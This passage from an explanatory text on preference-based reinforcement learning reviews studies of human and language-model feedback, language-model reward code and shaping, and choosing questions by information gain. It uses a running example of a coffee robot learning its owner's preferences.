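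This is good evidence that the method can save real people some work. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the instructions told participants to choose the clip in which the pole had swung higher and to treat rapid spinning as usually worse than barely moving. Anyone who followed these instructions would have given much the same answers, whatever they personally liked.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of human and simulated teachers. It used REED and collected answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The tasks were to teach a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, with 1,000 comparisons per task. The scores are again relative to an agent trained on the true reward.

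| Task | Up to the last round of questions: people | Simulated teacher | Afterwards: people | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents taught by people did as well as those taught by the simulated teacher until the last round of questions, after which they fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think that people find clips harder to judge once the behaviour is nearly right. That would be a problem for Ana, whose preferences may matter most when the robot can already deliver coffee and the only question is how. It also suggests some caution about the results of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which found human answers similar to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated ones on most of its Atari games. Metcalf and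 colleagues used REED in every reward model, so their study cannot show how many human answers REED saves.

In the first round, people and the simulated teacher judged the same clips and gave the same answer on 58 to 75 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. The agents trained on human answers nevertheless did better at that stage than those trained on the simulated teacher's. Agreement among people was also low, at about 0.1 at the start and 0.45 at the end, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Training only on the pairs with the most agreement made the agents worse at standing and walking than training on a random selection.

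Participants again received a description of the task and chose the clip that was the better example of it. The figure that learned to "walk" from their answers had both feet off the ground at times, so it was running. If some participants preferred a slower walk, the majority vote removed their answers before the reward model could learn from them.

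## Getting task knowledge and common sense from language and vision models

A robot that learns only from its own recorded experience can't know what is behind a door until it has opened it. If the door is locked and the key is in another room, a robot that explores at random may take a very long time to get through even once. Most adults could tell it to fetch the key first, and so could a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that includes many descriptions of everyday tasks like this. Vision-language models also accept images.

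Such a model is an obvious source of guidance that doesn't use up Ana's patience. But its answers can be wrong, and the damage from a wrong answer depends on the form in which the robot receives it.

| What the language model supplies | What people give it | How errors come to light | What an unnoticed error can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, turned into shaping reward | The task and a description of the surroundings | A checker rejects impossible steps | Slow down learning |
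| First estimates of Q-values | The task and the simulator's settings | Experience overwrites them | Slow down learning, or keep the agent away from useful experience |
| A domain model, which lists what each action needs and does | A description of the actions in words | People read it, or the robot tries the actions | Produce plans that fail |
| Reward code | The task and a description of the environment in code | Someone runs it, trains an agent on it and looks at the result | Change the goal |
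| Comparisons of clips | The task and pairs of clips | Mostly by averaging over many answers | Change the goal, unless they are used only for shaping |

### Plans that become shaping rewards

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model write a plan for an easier version of the agent's task that has no randomness. In the real task, the outcomes of actions are partly random and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. For short tasks, the plan lists single movements, such as turning left. For longer tasks, it lists sub-goals, such as picking up a key and opening a door.

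A checker, which is an ordinary program containing the rules of the environment, then goes through the plan and works out which actions are possible at each point. In one small maze, the language model's plan has the agent pick up the key and then walk forward while the door is still shut. The checker rejects the step, adds it to a list of impossible actions in the prompt, and queries the model for another.

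The finished plan defines the potential function for potential-based shaping. If the plan consists of sub-goals, the potential of a state is the number of sub-goals achieved there, so the agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up the key and loses it if it drops the key. If the plan consists of single movements, each state-action pair in the plan gets a potential. A bad plan can slow the agent's learning, but the shaping theorem guarantees that it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

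Bhambri and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B on three small mazes. Without the checker, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote a valid plan, and only for an empty room. With the checker, all four models crossed the empty room, but only GPT-3.5 got through the maze with the locked door. The checker tests whether a step is possible but not whether it is useful, so a model could keep repeating possible but pointless moves until it ran out of attempts.

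Some of the models were better at naming sub-goals. In three larger games, Claude Haiku listed every sub-goal correctly when it wrote the whole plan at once. It did worse with the checker, which prompted it for one step at a time. In a household game, its share of correct sub-goals fell from 100 to 47 per cent. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models plan better when they write the whole plan at once.

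Complete plans sped up learning most in the maze with the locked door, less in a maze with lava, and hardly at all in the empty room, where the task requires little knowledge. Incomplete lists of movements didn't help. In the larger games, however, shaping with just one of the four or five sub-goals beat ordinary Q-learning, and complete plans did much better still. The results are learning curves, with no overall figure for how much less experience the agent needed.

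All four language models are far behind those available in 2026, so their scores on the mazes are out of date. Even with better models, the checker needs to know the rules of the environment. Someone who already has those rules could often give them to a conventional planning program instead. Bhambri and colleagues answer that such planners work in a narrow set of domains, while language models apply more widely.

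### Knowledge that does not depend on the task

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models*, leave the task out of the prompt altogether. An agent explores with no goal except to see new things, and a program describes its clips in words. The language model then supplies general knowledge about the environment, for instance that it is good to avoid walls or pick up food. It does this in one of three ways:

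- It writes a function that scores states, and improves it over 20 rounds.
- It compares pairs of five-step clips, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the answers into scores.
- It suggests goals the agent might pursue. A state's score is then how closely the agent's recent history matches the best-fitting goal.

All three kinds of score, including those from comparisons, serve as potentials. So even if the language model keeps picking clips in which the coffee robot is near Ana's door, the robot gains nothing by waiting there. The danger comes from using the fitted score as reward, not from the comparisons themselves.

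The method helped on tasks that the exploring agent had not seen. Its data contained no keys and nothing purple, yet later agents learned to find keys and purple objects faster than agents using standard exploration methods. Agents with background knowledge also succeeded at visiting two objects in the right order, which agents using the standard methods hardly ever did. Zhang and colleagues found gains in Crafter too, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

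The written functions depended most on the quality of the language model. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, could not write valid code, but its comparisons and suggested goals were only slightly less useful than GPT-4's. Clips from an agent acting at random worked well enough for the grid tasks but less well for making a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, probably because a random agent seldom does anything relevant. In 2026, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* extended the general approach to potentials from images.

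*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) leaves the reward unchanged and has GPT-4o write code that lists states, actions and estimated Q-values. GPT-4o gives positive values to actions that should help and values of zero or less to those that shouldn't. For example, if a drawer is in front of a robot arm, moving the arm backwards gets a low value. The agent trains briefly on these estimates early on, then learns from experience in the usual way.

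Wiewiora showed something similar about shaping, which works like starting Q-values that experience later corrects. Wu's proof relies on the fact that each full round of updates multiplies the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at most the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.99 and the language model's worst estimate is off by 10, the error is at most 3.7 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 500.

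The proof compares estimates that learn from the same data, but the advice affects which data the agent collects, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If low estimates keep the coffee robot out of the hall, it may never record that the hall is dry. The proof also covers only estimates stored in a table, but Wu's agents use neural networks.

Even so, Wu reports an average improvement across 20 simulated tasks of 17 per cent over the best competing algorithm on each task, and 55 per cent over TD3, which Q-shaping builds on. Wu measured how many steps an agent needed to reach 80 per cent of the best performance. TD3 alone failed to reach that level within a million steps on three of four robot-arm tasks, but with GPT-4o's estimates it succeeded on all four, and needed only 30,000 steps to learn to close a door. Q-shaping also benefited from starting 20 agents and dropping the weaker half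 early, though Wu's tests suggest that this accounts for a small part of the gain.

Wu also asked five language models to write such a function ten times each. Four wrote it correctly every time. The fifth, from Google's Gemini family, wrote bug-free code in only two of ten attempts.

### Writing down the rules

A plan describes one way through the house. A domain model describes the rules, and a planner can use them to find a route for any errand. The usual notation, PDDL, lists for each action what has to be true beforehand, what becomes true and what stops being true. An entry for Ana's house might read as follows:

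- Action: open the study door.
- Needs: the robot is beside the door, the door is closed, and the gripper is empty.
- Makes true: the door is open.
- Makes false: the door is closed.

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) get such entries from a language model in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. Bhambri and colleagues, who use the technique for their longer tasks, say that language models can translate ordinary-language instructions into an approximate domain model, though the result can contain errors.

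The form makes those errors fairly easy to find. Suppose the language model omits the requirement that the gripper be empty. The planner then produces a plan in which the robot opens the door while holding Ana's cup. When this is tried, the door stays shut, and the robot's records show that one entry is wrong. Someone reading the entry might have noticed the omission before then. Correcting it takes one line, which applies to every future plan that involves the door.

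An agent can also use a domain model that nobody has corrected. In *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) take sub-goals from an inexact model and have the agent learn several different ways of reaching each one. If the robot blocks its own path by opening the study door from the wrong side, another way of opening the door may still let the robot through. The three larger games in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments come from this work.

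The entry for the door contains no preferences. Ana's rule about calls can be a separate condition on which plans are acceptable, so the entry doesn't have to change if she changes her mind. The separation isn't perfect, because somebody has to choose which facts the domain model includes. If it has no term for "Ana is on a call", the planner cannot follow her rule, however accurate the rest is. A language model that wasn't given the rule might well leave that term out.

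### Code that computes the reward

Many researchers would gladly hand over the job of writing reward functions. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were sub-optimal.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4 a sentence about the goal, a short Python description of the robot and its surroundings, and some functions that might be useful. GPT-4 returns a program that scores every step. If the goal is to push a chair to a marked spot, the program might reward the robot for moving its gripper close to the chair and penalise it when the chair tips too far.

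The system runs the program and sends any error messages back to GPT-4, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. This catches programs that crash but not programs that reward the wrong thing, so people also watch a video of the trained agent and describe what is wrong. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent when GPT-4 had started from an expert's example for a similar task. The comments helped less without such an example.

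Agents trained on GPT-4's programs did about as well as agents trained on experts' reward functions, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Xie and colleagues also taught simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip for a one-legged robot. They judged success themselves from videos and reported rates between 94 and 100 per cent.

Eureka searches more widely. It gives GPT-4 the environment's source code without the reward, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. An agent trains on each, and a fitness function scores how well each agent does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. A full search has five rounds, for a total of 80 programs. Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of them, with an average normalised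 improvement of 52 per cent.

All that training takes a lot of computation, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to reduce with automatic feedback on the code in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. Wu reports that Q-shaping's peak performance on four robot-arm tasks averaged 254 per cent higher than that of the better of Text2Reward and Eureka. However, Wu ran Eureka for only one round to save time, so the comparison shows little about Eureka's full search.

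Ma and colleagues take their distinction between fitness and reward from Singh and colleagues. Because the fitness function contains the goal, Eureka has some protection against bad reward programs. If a program rewards a robot hand for gripping a pen but the pen never spins, the program scores low and the search drops it.

The protection covers only what the fitness function measures. The designers of the 29 tasks had already written a fitness function for each task, but nobody has written one for Ana. If the people who build her robot use cups delivered per hour as the measure, the search will favour programs that send the robot through the study, because that route is shorter. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) brings people back into the process by refining reward programs with their feedback on videos.

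Text2Reward and Eureka both used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A current model would probably write better programs from the same prompts, but it would have no more information about Ana.

### One fact about a door, in two forms

Suppose the coffee robot learns from a language model that it has to open the study door before it can go through. This information is true and concerns only the structure of the task.

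As part of a plan, opening the door becomes a sub-goal. The potential is 1 once the robot has the cup, 2 once the door is open as well, and 0 again when the trip ends. The robot gets an extra reward of 1 for opening the door and nothing for standing next to it. At the end of the trip, it loses all the extra reward it gained. The extra reward for the whole trip is therefore zero, so it can only help the robot find the way sooner.

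As reward code, the same fact could become a line that adds 1 for every step the door is open. Suppose a trip ends when the robot delivers the coffee, for a reward of 10, or after 50 steps. If the robot opens the door on step 5 and delivers on step 15, it earns 10 for the open door and 10 for the delivery. If it stands in the doorway until time runs out, it earns 45. Anyone who trained a robot on this code would notice that no coffee arrived, and Eureka's fitness function would also show the failure.

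A smaller mistake is harder to catch. Suppose instead that the code gives a one-time bonus of 4 for opening the study door. When the floor is dry and Ana is on a call, the short way through the study is worth 4.4 and the detour is worth 8. The bonus raises the short way to 8.4, so the robot interrupts her. The coffee arrives quickly, the code runs without errors, and the number of delivered cups looks normal. If the same bonus had been given as a potential, it would have been subtracted later, and the detour would still have been better.

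### Letting a model compare clips

The language model can also answer the queries in the person's place. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) show a model two observations and ask which is more likely to indicate progress towards the goal. They fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and train an agent on it. They compare this with three other ways of getting a reward: asking for a score from 0 to 5, asking for code, and measuring how closely the observation matches a description of the goal.

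Comparisons were the only method that worked in all four test domains, which were web pages, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Code could do as well on the robot arm, but it needed more help:

| Source of the reward for the robot arm | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code from GPT-4o, using images | None | 0% |
| Code from GPT-4o, using images | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
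| Code from GPT-4o, using the robot's own measurements | None | 5% |
| Code from GPT-4o, using the robot's own measurements | Knowledge of the environment's functions | 76% |
| Code from Llama 3 70B, using the robot's own measurements | Knowledge of the environment's functions | 10% |
| Comparisons by PaliGemma, using images | No demonstrations or such knowledge | 72% |

PaliGemma is a small open model, so good comparisons seem to require less ability than good code, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But when the arm had to sweep an object into a hole, PaliGemma's comparisons led to a success rate of only 15 per cent until Klissarov and colleagues trained it on about 100 images with captions by GPT-4o.

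The language models were surprisingly poor at predicting dynamics, getting the next observation right 65 per cent of the time on the web pages, 28 per cent in Wordle and never in NetHack. They could still recognise progress in familiar games. Wordle marks correct letters in green, misplaced ones in yellow and wrong ones in black. When Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colours meant, the model's comparisons became a poor guide to the best play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt fixed this. A language model's common sense about houses could fail in the same way in a house with unusual doors.

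A bigger worry is that the reward models' scores matched the value function of a well-trained agent better than they matched the true reward. In Wordle, the match with value was almost perfect. A reward model that has learned value can leave the coffee robot standing at Ana's door. Klissarov and colleagues see the match with value as an advantage, because the agent gets reward for important steps early on. In a small maze, the reward model gave high scores for picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned in a fraction of the usual time.

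It mostly did no harm in these experiments. The agents scored 89.9 on average, against 86.3 for agents trained on rewards that people had designed. In NetHack, though, an earlier system by Klissarov and others divided the learned reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen the same observation. The second visit earns an eighth of the first reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so even an agent that stayed forever would collect only about 1.2 times the first reward. The division was meant to encourage exploration, but it also removes most of the incentive to keep collecting reward for a means to an end.

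When Klissarov and colleagues left out the division, they had to replace it with several other measures. They used a prompt that discouraged repetition, had the language model compare sequences instead of single observations, and kept querying it throughout training. Performance collapsed when they collected answers only before training. Ibarz and colleagues had found much the same with their Atari agents.

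### Gaits and backflips

Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LAPP*, apply comparisons to harder robot tasks. GPT-4o mini receives a description of the desired behaviour and numerical records of two stretches of movement, such as speed, height and which feet touch the ground. It picks the better one, or marks the pair as equal or incomparable. The agent then maximises

r = βr_p + r_E

where r_E is a reward that experts designed for the task, r_p is the reward model's estimate from the comparisons, and β is a weight. This is an ordinary sum with no potential in it, so the comparisons can change what the agent aims for.

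To allow for errors, Jian and colleagues assume that GPT-4o mini answers at random 15 per cent of the time. If the reward model gives clip A a probability P of winning, training uses 0.85P + 0.075 instead. This never exceeds 92.5 per cent, so a few wrong answers don't distort the reward model much. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds a second check on each comparison to catch random answers. Both precautions help with answers that vary by chance, but if the language model always favours the same clip for a reason Ana doesn't share, it will pass the second check every time.

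On three tasks with simulated robot hands, the comparisons raised success rates from 91–96 per cent to 97–99 per cent. They sped up learning for a four-legged robot on flat ground, stairs and obstacles, but not on slopes and waves, which were already easy. The most striking result was a backflip, in which the robot turned a full 360 degrees, compared with 49 degrees using the same expert reward without comparisons and 53 using a reward from Eureka. Jian and colleagues made the backflip easier during training, for instance by reducing the robot's weight, but did so for all three methods. A full training run cost about $3 in language model fees.

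The reward model could also undo what the agent had already learned. In a task with a kettle and a cup, Jian and colleagues tried a simpler reward model and, separately, one that learned from older clips as well as recent ones. In both cases the agent improved at first, but its success rate then dropped to 20 per cent, even though the expert reward was present throughout.

### The preferences that come with the facts

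When a language model gives the order in which to open a door and walk through it, physical facts about the house determine the right answer. When it writes reward code for "bring Ana her coffee", the code also settles how fast the robot should go, how near it may pass to people and which rooms it may enter, even if only by leaving these out. Ana has not mentioned most of them. If the model instead compares a quick delivery with a quiet one, its choice also settles questions like these for her. The objection to both reward code and comparisons is that they mix default preferences with facts without marking which is which.

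In one example from Xie and colleagues, a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Pulling the edge is more likely to cause damage, and nearly everyone would choose the handle, so a good default is useful. In the other example, GPT-4 wrote code meant to teach a four-legged robot to lie down. The robot lay the wrong way up for the user, who had to add that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up". Someone else might have been happy with the first version, so this was a preference, and it came to light only because the user watched a video of the robot.

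In another task, opening a door, GPT-4's code left out the last stage of the experts' reward, in which the robot steadies the door. The agent learned faster than with the experts' reward, and Xie and colleagues count this among the cases where GPT-4 did better. But GPT-4's reward omits part of the task for anyone who wants the door to stay still.

People who write prompts add preferences too. Klissarov and colleagues prompted the language model to prefer a high score in NetHack, for instance from killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. A different prompt produced an agent that explored more. By asking for quick or slow steps in the prompt, Jian and colleagues could make the four-legged robot take 4.5 or 1.7 steps a second at the same speed. A language model's comparisons can therefore reflect a stated preference quite precisely, but they will still tend to favour some way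 of walking when nobody states one.

Telling people to state everything is not much of a solution. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped* (2025) points out that most people don't know the difference between a pace and a trot, or what a given step frequency looks like, so they can't describe the gait they want until they have seen a few. Similarly, Ana might not discover that she dislikes the sound of her robot's wheels in the hall until she has heard it for a week.

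The best reply is to ask language models only for information that an agent can check against its observations. A robot can test a domain model's description of a door by trying the handle. The poor predictions in NetHack are then less of a problem, because the next observation exposes each mistake. The robot can't test a default about interruptions this way. However often it enters the study, nothing it records will show that it should have stayed out unless Ana tells it.

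This works well for domain models and less well for plans. The checker can confirm that the route through the study is possible, but the detour is possible too, and the language model's choice between them may reflect assumptions about what people want. Using that choice as a shaping potential does little harm, since the robot will still learn to take the detour if its reward includes Ana's rule. But shaping preserves whatever goal the reward sets, so it can't add the rule if the reward leaves it out.

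Reward code and comparisons are still useful where almost everyone wants the same thing, or where Ana can watch the result and object. Someone can also read reward code and find the line about the study door, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. Whether a language model can guess what a particular person wants has to be tested separately, against that person's own answers. Better models will make fewer mistakes about keys and doors, but they will also write code that works the first time, so Ana will have less reason to watch the video.

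## Choosing the questions that only the person can answer

The coffee robot can learn from its own records how often it spills, and it can get the rules about doors from a language model. It can then use all its questions to Ana to learn what she wants. She will answer only about twenty, so it has to choose them well.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot does not know four things about Ana: whether she minds it crossing the study during a call, whether she wants it to knock, whether she likes her cup full to the brim, and whether the noise of its wheels bothers her. Each question has two possible answers, so she may have any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 reward functions. The robot initially treats them as equally likely.

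Entropy measures how uncertain the robot is. If the possible reward functions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits, and sixteen equally likely functions have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The information gain of a question is how much its answer reduces the entropy on average. An ideal yes-or-no question divides the possibilities in half and gains one bit, the most any yes-or-no question can gain on average. The robot can therefore narrow sixteen functions to one with four ideal questions.

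Common sense can reduce the number of questions. If the robot assumes that everybody wants a knock and nobody wants hot coffee filled to the brim, it rules out twelve of the sixteen functions, and two answers are enough to identify the person's function among the remaining four.

But perhaps Ana hates knocking because her callers can hear it. Her true reward function is then among the twelve. After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of every function by how well that function predicted the answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A function whose probability starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever Ana answers. Once she has answered the two questions about the study and the wheels, one function is left and the entropy is zero, so the robot knocks without any sign that it is wrong.

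Treating the twelve functions as unlikely is safer than treating them as impossible. Suppose the four favoured functions get a probability of 24 per cent each and the other twelve share the remaining 4 per cent. The entropy is then 2.3 bits instead of 2, so the robot needs about a third of a question more if common sense is right. If common sense is wrong, the true function starts at odds of 72 to 1 against each favoured one. When Ana's answers are correct nine times out of ten, each answer that favours the true function over a rival improves its odds ninefold, so two such answers put it ahead. The robot still has to ask about knocking, but it is so confident of the answer that the question has an information gain of only about 0.18 bits, so it will ask about the study and the wheels first.

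A fact about the house, such as whether the floor is wet, rules out none of the sixteen reward functions, but it can show which questions matter. If the floor is wet, the detour is the better route whatever Ana thinks about interruptions, but if it is dry, the better route depends on her answer. Asking her about the study gains one bit in both cases, but affects what the robot does next only when the floor is dry. A robot that knows the dynamics can therefore ask about preferences when the answers would affect its actions.

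### Questions that people find easy

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, choose comparisons by information gain, which they also write in a second form:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the true reward function)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. If Ana likes two clips equally, neither she nor the robot can predict her answer, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the robot has no idea which clip she will pick but she is certain, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1. If the robot still has no idea and she picks the clip she prefers nine times out of ten, the second term is 0.47 and the gain is 0.53. Finding one reward function among sixteen then takes about eight answers instead of four.

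An older method, volume removal, chooses questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, regardless of whether the person can answer them. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores better by this standard than showing someone the same clip twice. Even when the clips differ, the difference may be too small to notice. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learning how fast to merge asks its owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour.

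Fifteen people tested the two methods on two simulated tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot arm. For each task, each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

Each question has a penalty in the same units as the information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best time to stop on average, and confirmed in simulation that the rule works on several tasks. Somebody still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of Ana's time. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the robot would never ask her about knocking.

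Information gain doesn't favour questions that only Ana can answer, either. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the robot has a correct model of the dynamics and is uncertain only about the reward weights, so every question concerns what the person wants. If the robot's model also left it uncertain whether the hall was slippery, a question about the hall could yield a full bit of information. A system designed to reserve Ana's answers for questions only she can answer should count only the reduction in uncertainty about her preferences.

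### Using other sources before asking

A demonstration can provide much of the information a robot needs before it asks its first question. In DemPref, an algorithm by Bıyık and colleagues, the person first shows the robot what to do, and the robot then asks for comparisons. They prove that this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. The demonstration contains the same information whenever it comes, but if it comes first, the robot can ask about whatever the demonstration left unclear.

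The argument is solid for a single question but weaker for a series, because the robot picks each question without planning the next, and a choice that looks best now can lead to a worse series. In simulations, taking the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered more. One demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on moving a robot arm.

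On the arm, three demonstrations worked worse than one, because good demonstrations are hard to give and poor ones pulled the robot's first guess away from the true reward. When 15 people taught a real arm, many had trouble steering it from a keyboard. The participants preferred the robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons to the one trained on five demonstrations. Several of the robots trained only on demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that they didn't reach for a goal close to it. A demonstration depends on people's ability to control the robot as well as on what they want, so it works better as a first guess that later answers can correct.

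Bıyık and colleagues point out that the same proof applies to any information the robot gets without choosing a question. By this reasoning, the robot should use its own records and common-sense knowledge from a language model before it asks Ana anything.

Earlier tasks are another such source. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on comparisons from ten tasks, such as opening windows and drawers, so that it needs only a few answers for an eleventh. Ordinary training would look for weights that fit all ten tasks at once. Their method, known as MAML, looks for starting weights ψ from which one small correction would fit any of them. It minimises

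L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D₁), D₁) + L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, D₂), D₂) + …

where D₁, D₂ and so on are the comparisons from each task, L is the misfit, ∇L is the direction in which the misfit grows fastest, and α is the size of the correction. Each time new answers arrive, the model returns to these starting weights and adapts to all the answers so far.

With a simulated teacher, the method succeeded almost every time on nearly all of six new robot-arm tasks, using a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE's developers had used. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few. When Hejna and Sadigh then tried the method with people, some of the questions were unanswerable. They had been choosing pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, and people could see no difference between the two options in many of these pairs. They let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random.

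With human answers, PEBBLE never learned to close a window, but it made some progress on closing a door. Hejna and Sadigh suspect that this is because an agent can close a door by slamming its arm into it, whereas their own model had learned from earlier tasks to reward grasping the handle first. They count this as a case where the earlier tasks hindered their model. Slamming the door scores as well as any other way of closing it, but most people would probably prefer that the agent use the handle. Earlier tasks can therefore teach a model other people's preferences along with facts about how handles work, and Ana may need to use some of her answers to undo some of those preferences.

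### Letting a language model write the options

In-Context Preference Learning, or ICPL, goes further and has a language model write the candidate reward functions. Yu and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's code, and writes six reward functions that run without errors.
2. An agent trains on each function. The person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst.
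3. GPT-4 receives the code behind both, along with records of how the parts of the reward changed during training and notes on how each round's best function differs from the last. It then writes six new functions.
4. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore need 45 comparisons, and the final choice brings the total to 49.

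The person's answers contain little information. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so each round gives at most 4.9 bits, and the final choice adds at most 2.3. The total is at most 27 bits, about as much as four characters of plain text. A reward function is much longer than that, so nearly everything in it has to come from GPT-4.

The main tests used nine simulated robot tasks, and a program picked the best and worst agents by each task's own score. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PEBBLE, SURF and PrefPPO, an algorithm that also fits a reward model to comparisons. Every method got full marks on balancing a pole and balancing a ball, so the table shows only the other seven tasks. Higher scores are better, but scores on different tasks are not comparable.

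| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 15,000 | GPT-4's code, no feedback | ICPL, 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.90 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Robot dog following commands | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Running, four legs | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Running, humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
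| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three competing methods on these seven tasks, even when those methods used 15,000. It also roughly matched Eureka, which gives the language model the actual task scores. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold.

Most of this saving comes from GPT-4's knowledge of the tasks. The best of 30 functions it wrote without any feedback already beat PEBBLE trained on 15,000 comparisons on every task in the table. On every task except four-legged running, that margin makes up most of ICPL's lead over PEBBLE. PEBBLE seems to need most of its comparisons to learn things that a language model could have supplied, such as that a running figure should stay upright.

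The scores also overstate typical performance, since each is the best result from five repetitions of the whole experiment. Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's average results are better than the competitors' too. ICPL needs a lot of computing in place of human answers, because it trains 30 agents over five rounds.

Seven volunteers then took the program's place. Five of them taught five of the tasks, and the results were on average about 18 per cent better than GPT-4's code without feedback, compared with 27 per cent when the program chose. Much of the volunteers' average gain came from the quadcopter. The gains were 19 per cent for four-legged running, 13 per cent for the Shadow hand, and only about 1 per cent for the humanoid and the Allegro hand.

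The other two volunteers worked on a task with no score, making a humanoid jump like a real human. GPT-4's functions usually produced a figure that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got it off the ground but didn't look like a human jump. In the first round, one volunteer passed over this jump and chose a figure whose movement looked like an attempt to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the figure bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off. Yu and colleagues showed 20 other people this jump and the best one made without feedback, and 17 preferred the one made with the volunteer's feedback.

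The jumping task is better evidence about preferences than the scored tasks, although most people seem to agree on what a human jump looks like. The volunteer's first choice was also a kind of guidance, because the crouching figure was a promising start even though it stayed on the ground. An algorithm that fitted a reward model to that choice might have learned to reward crouching. In ICPL, the choice only affects which functions GPT-4 writes next, and the volunteer can reject a crouching figure in the following round.

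Ana might find waiting harder than choosing, since each round of training takes several hours. Yu and colleagues also found that the results depend on how varied the first reward functions are. If none of the functions GPT-4 writes for the coffee robot covers phone calls, Ana still has to pick one of the six videos as the best, even if she dislikes them all.

### When the robot has no term for what she wants

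Like many methods that learn from few answers, DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features listed in advance. Suppose the only feature on the coffee robot's list is travel time. Ana picks the three-minute detour over the one-minute route through the study in eight pairs of clips out of ten, because she is on a call in those eight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward of about 0.69 for each extra minute fits these answers best. This reward treats waiting as something Ana enjoys, so the robot will take the longest route it can find. Another ninety answers in the same proportions would leave the estimate unchanged and reduce the uncertainty around it.

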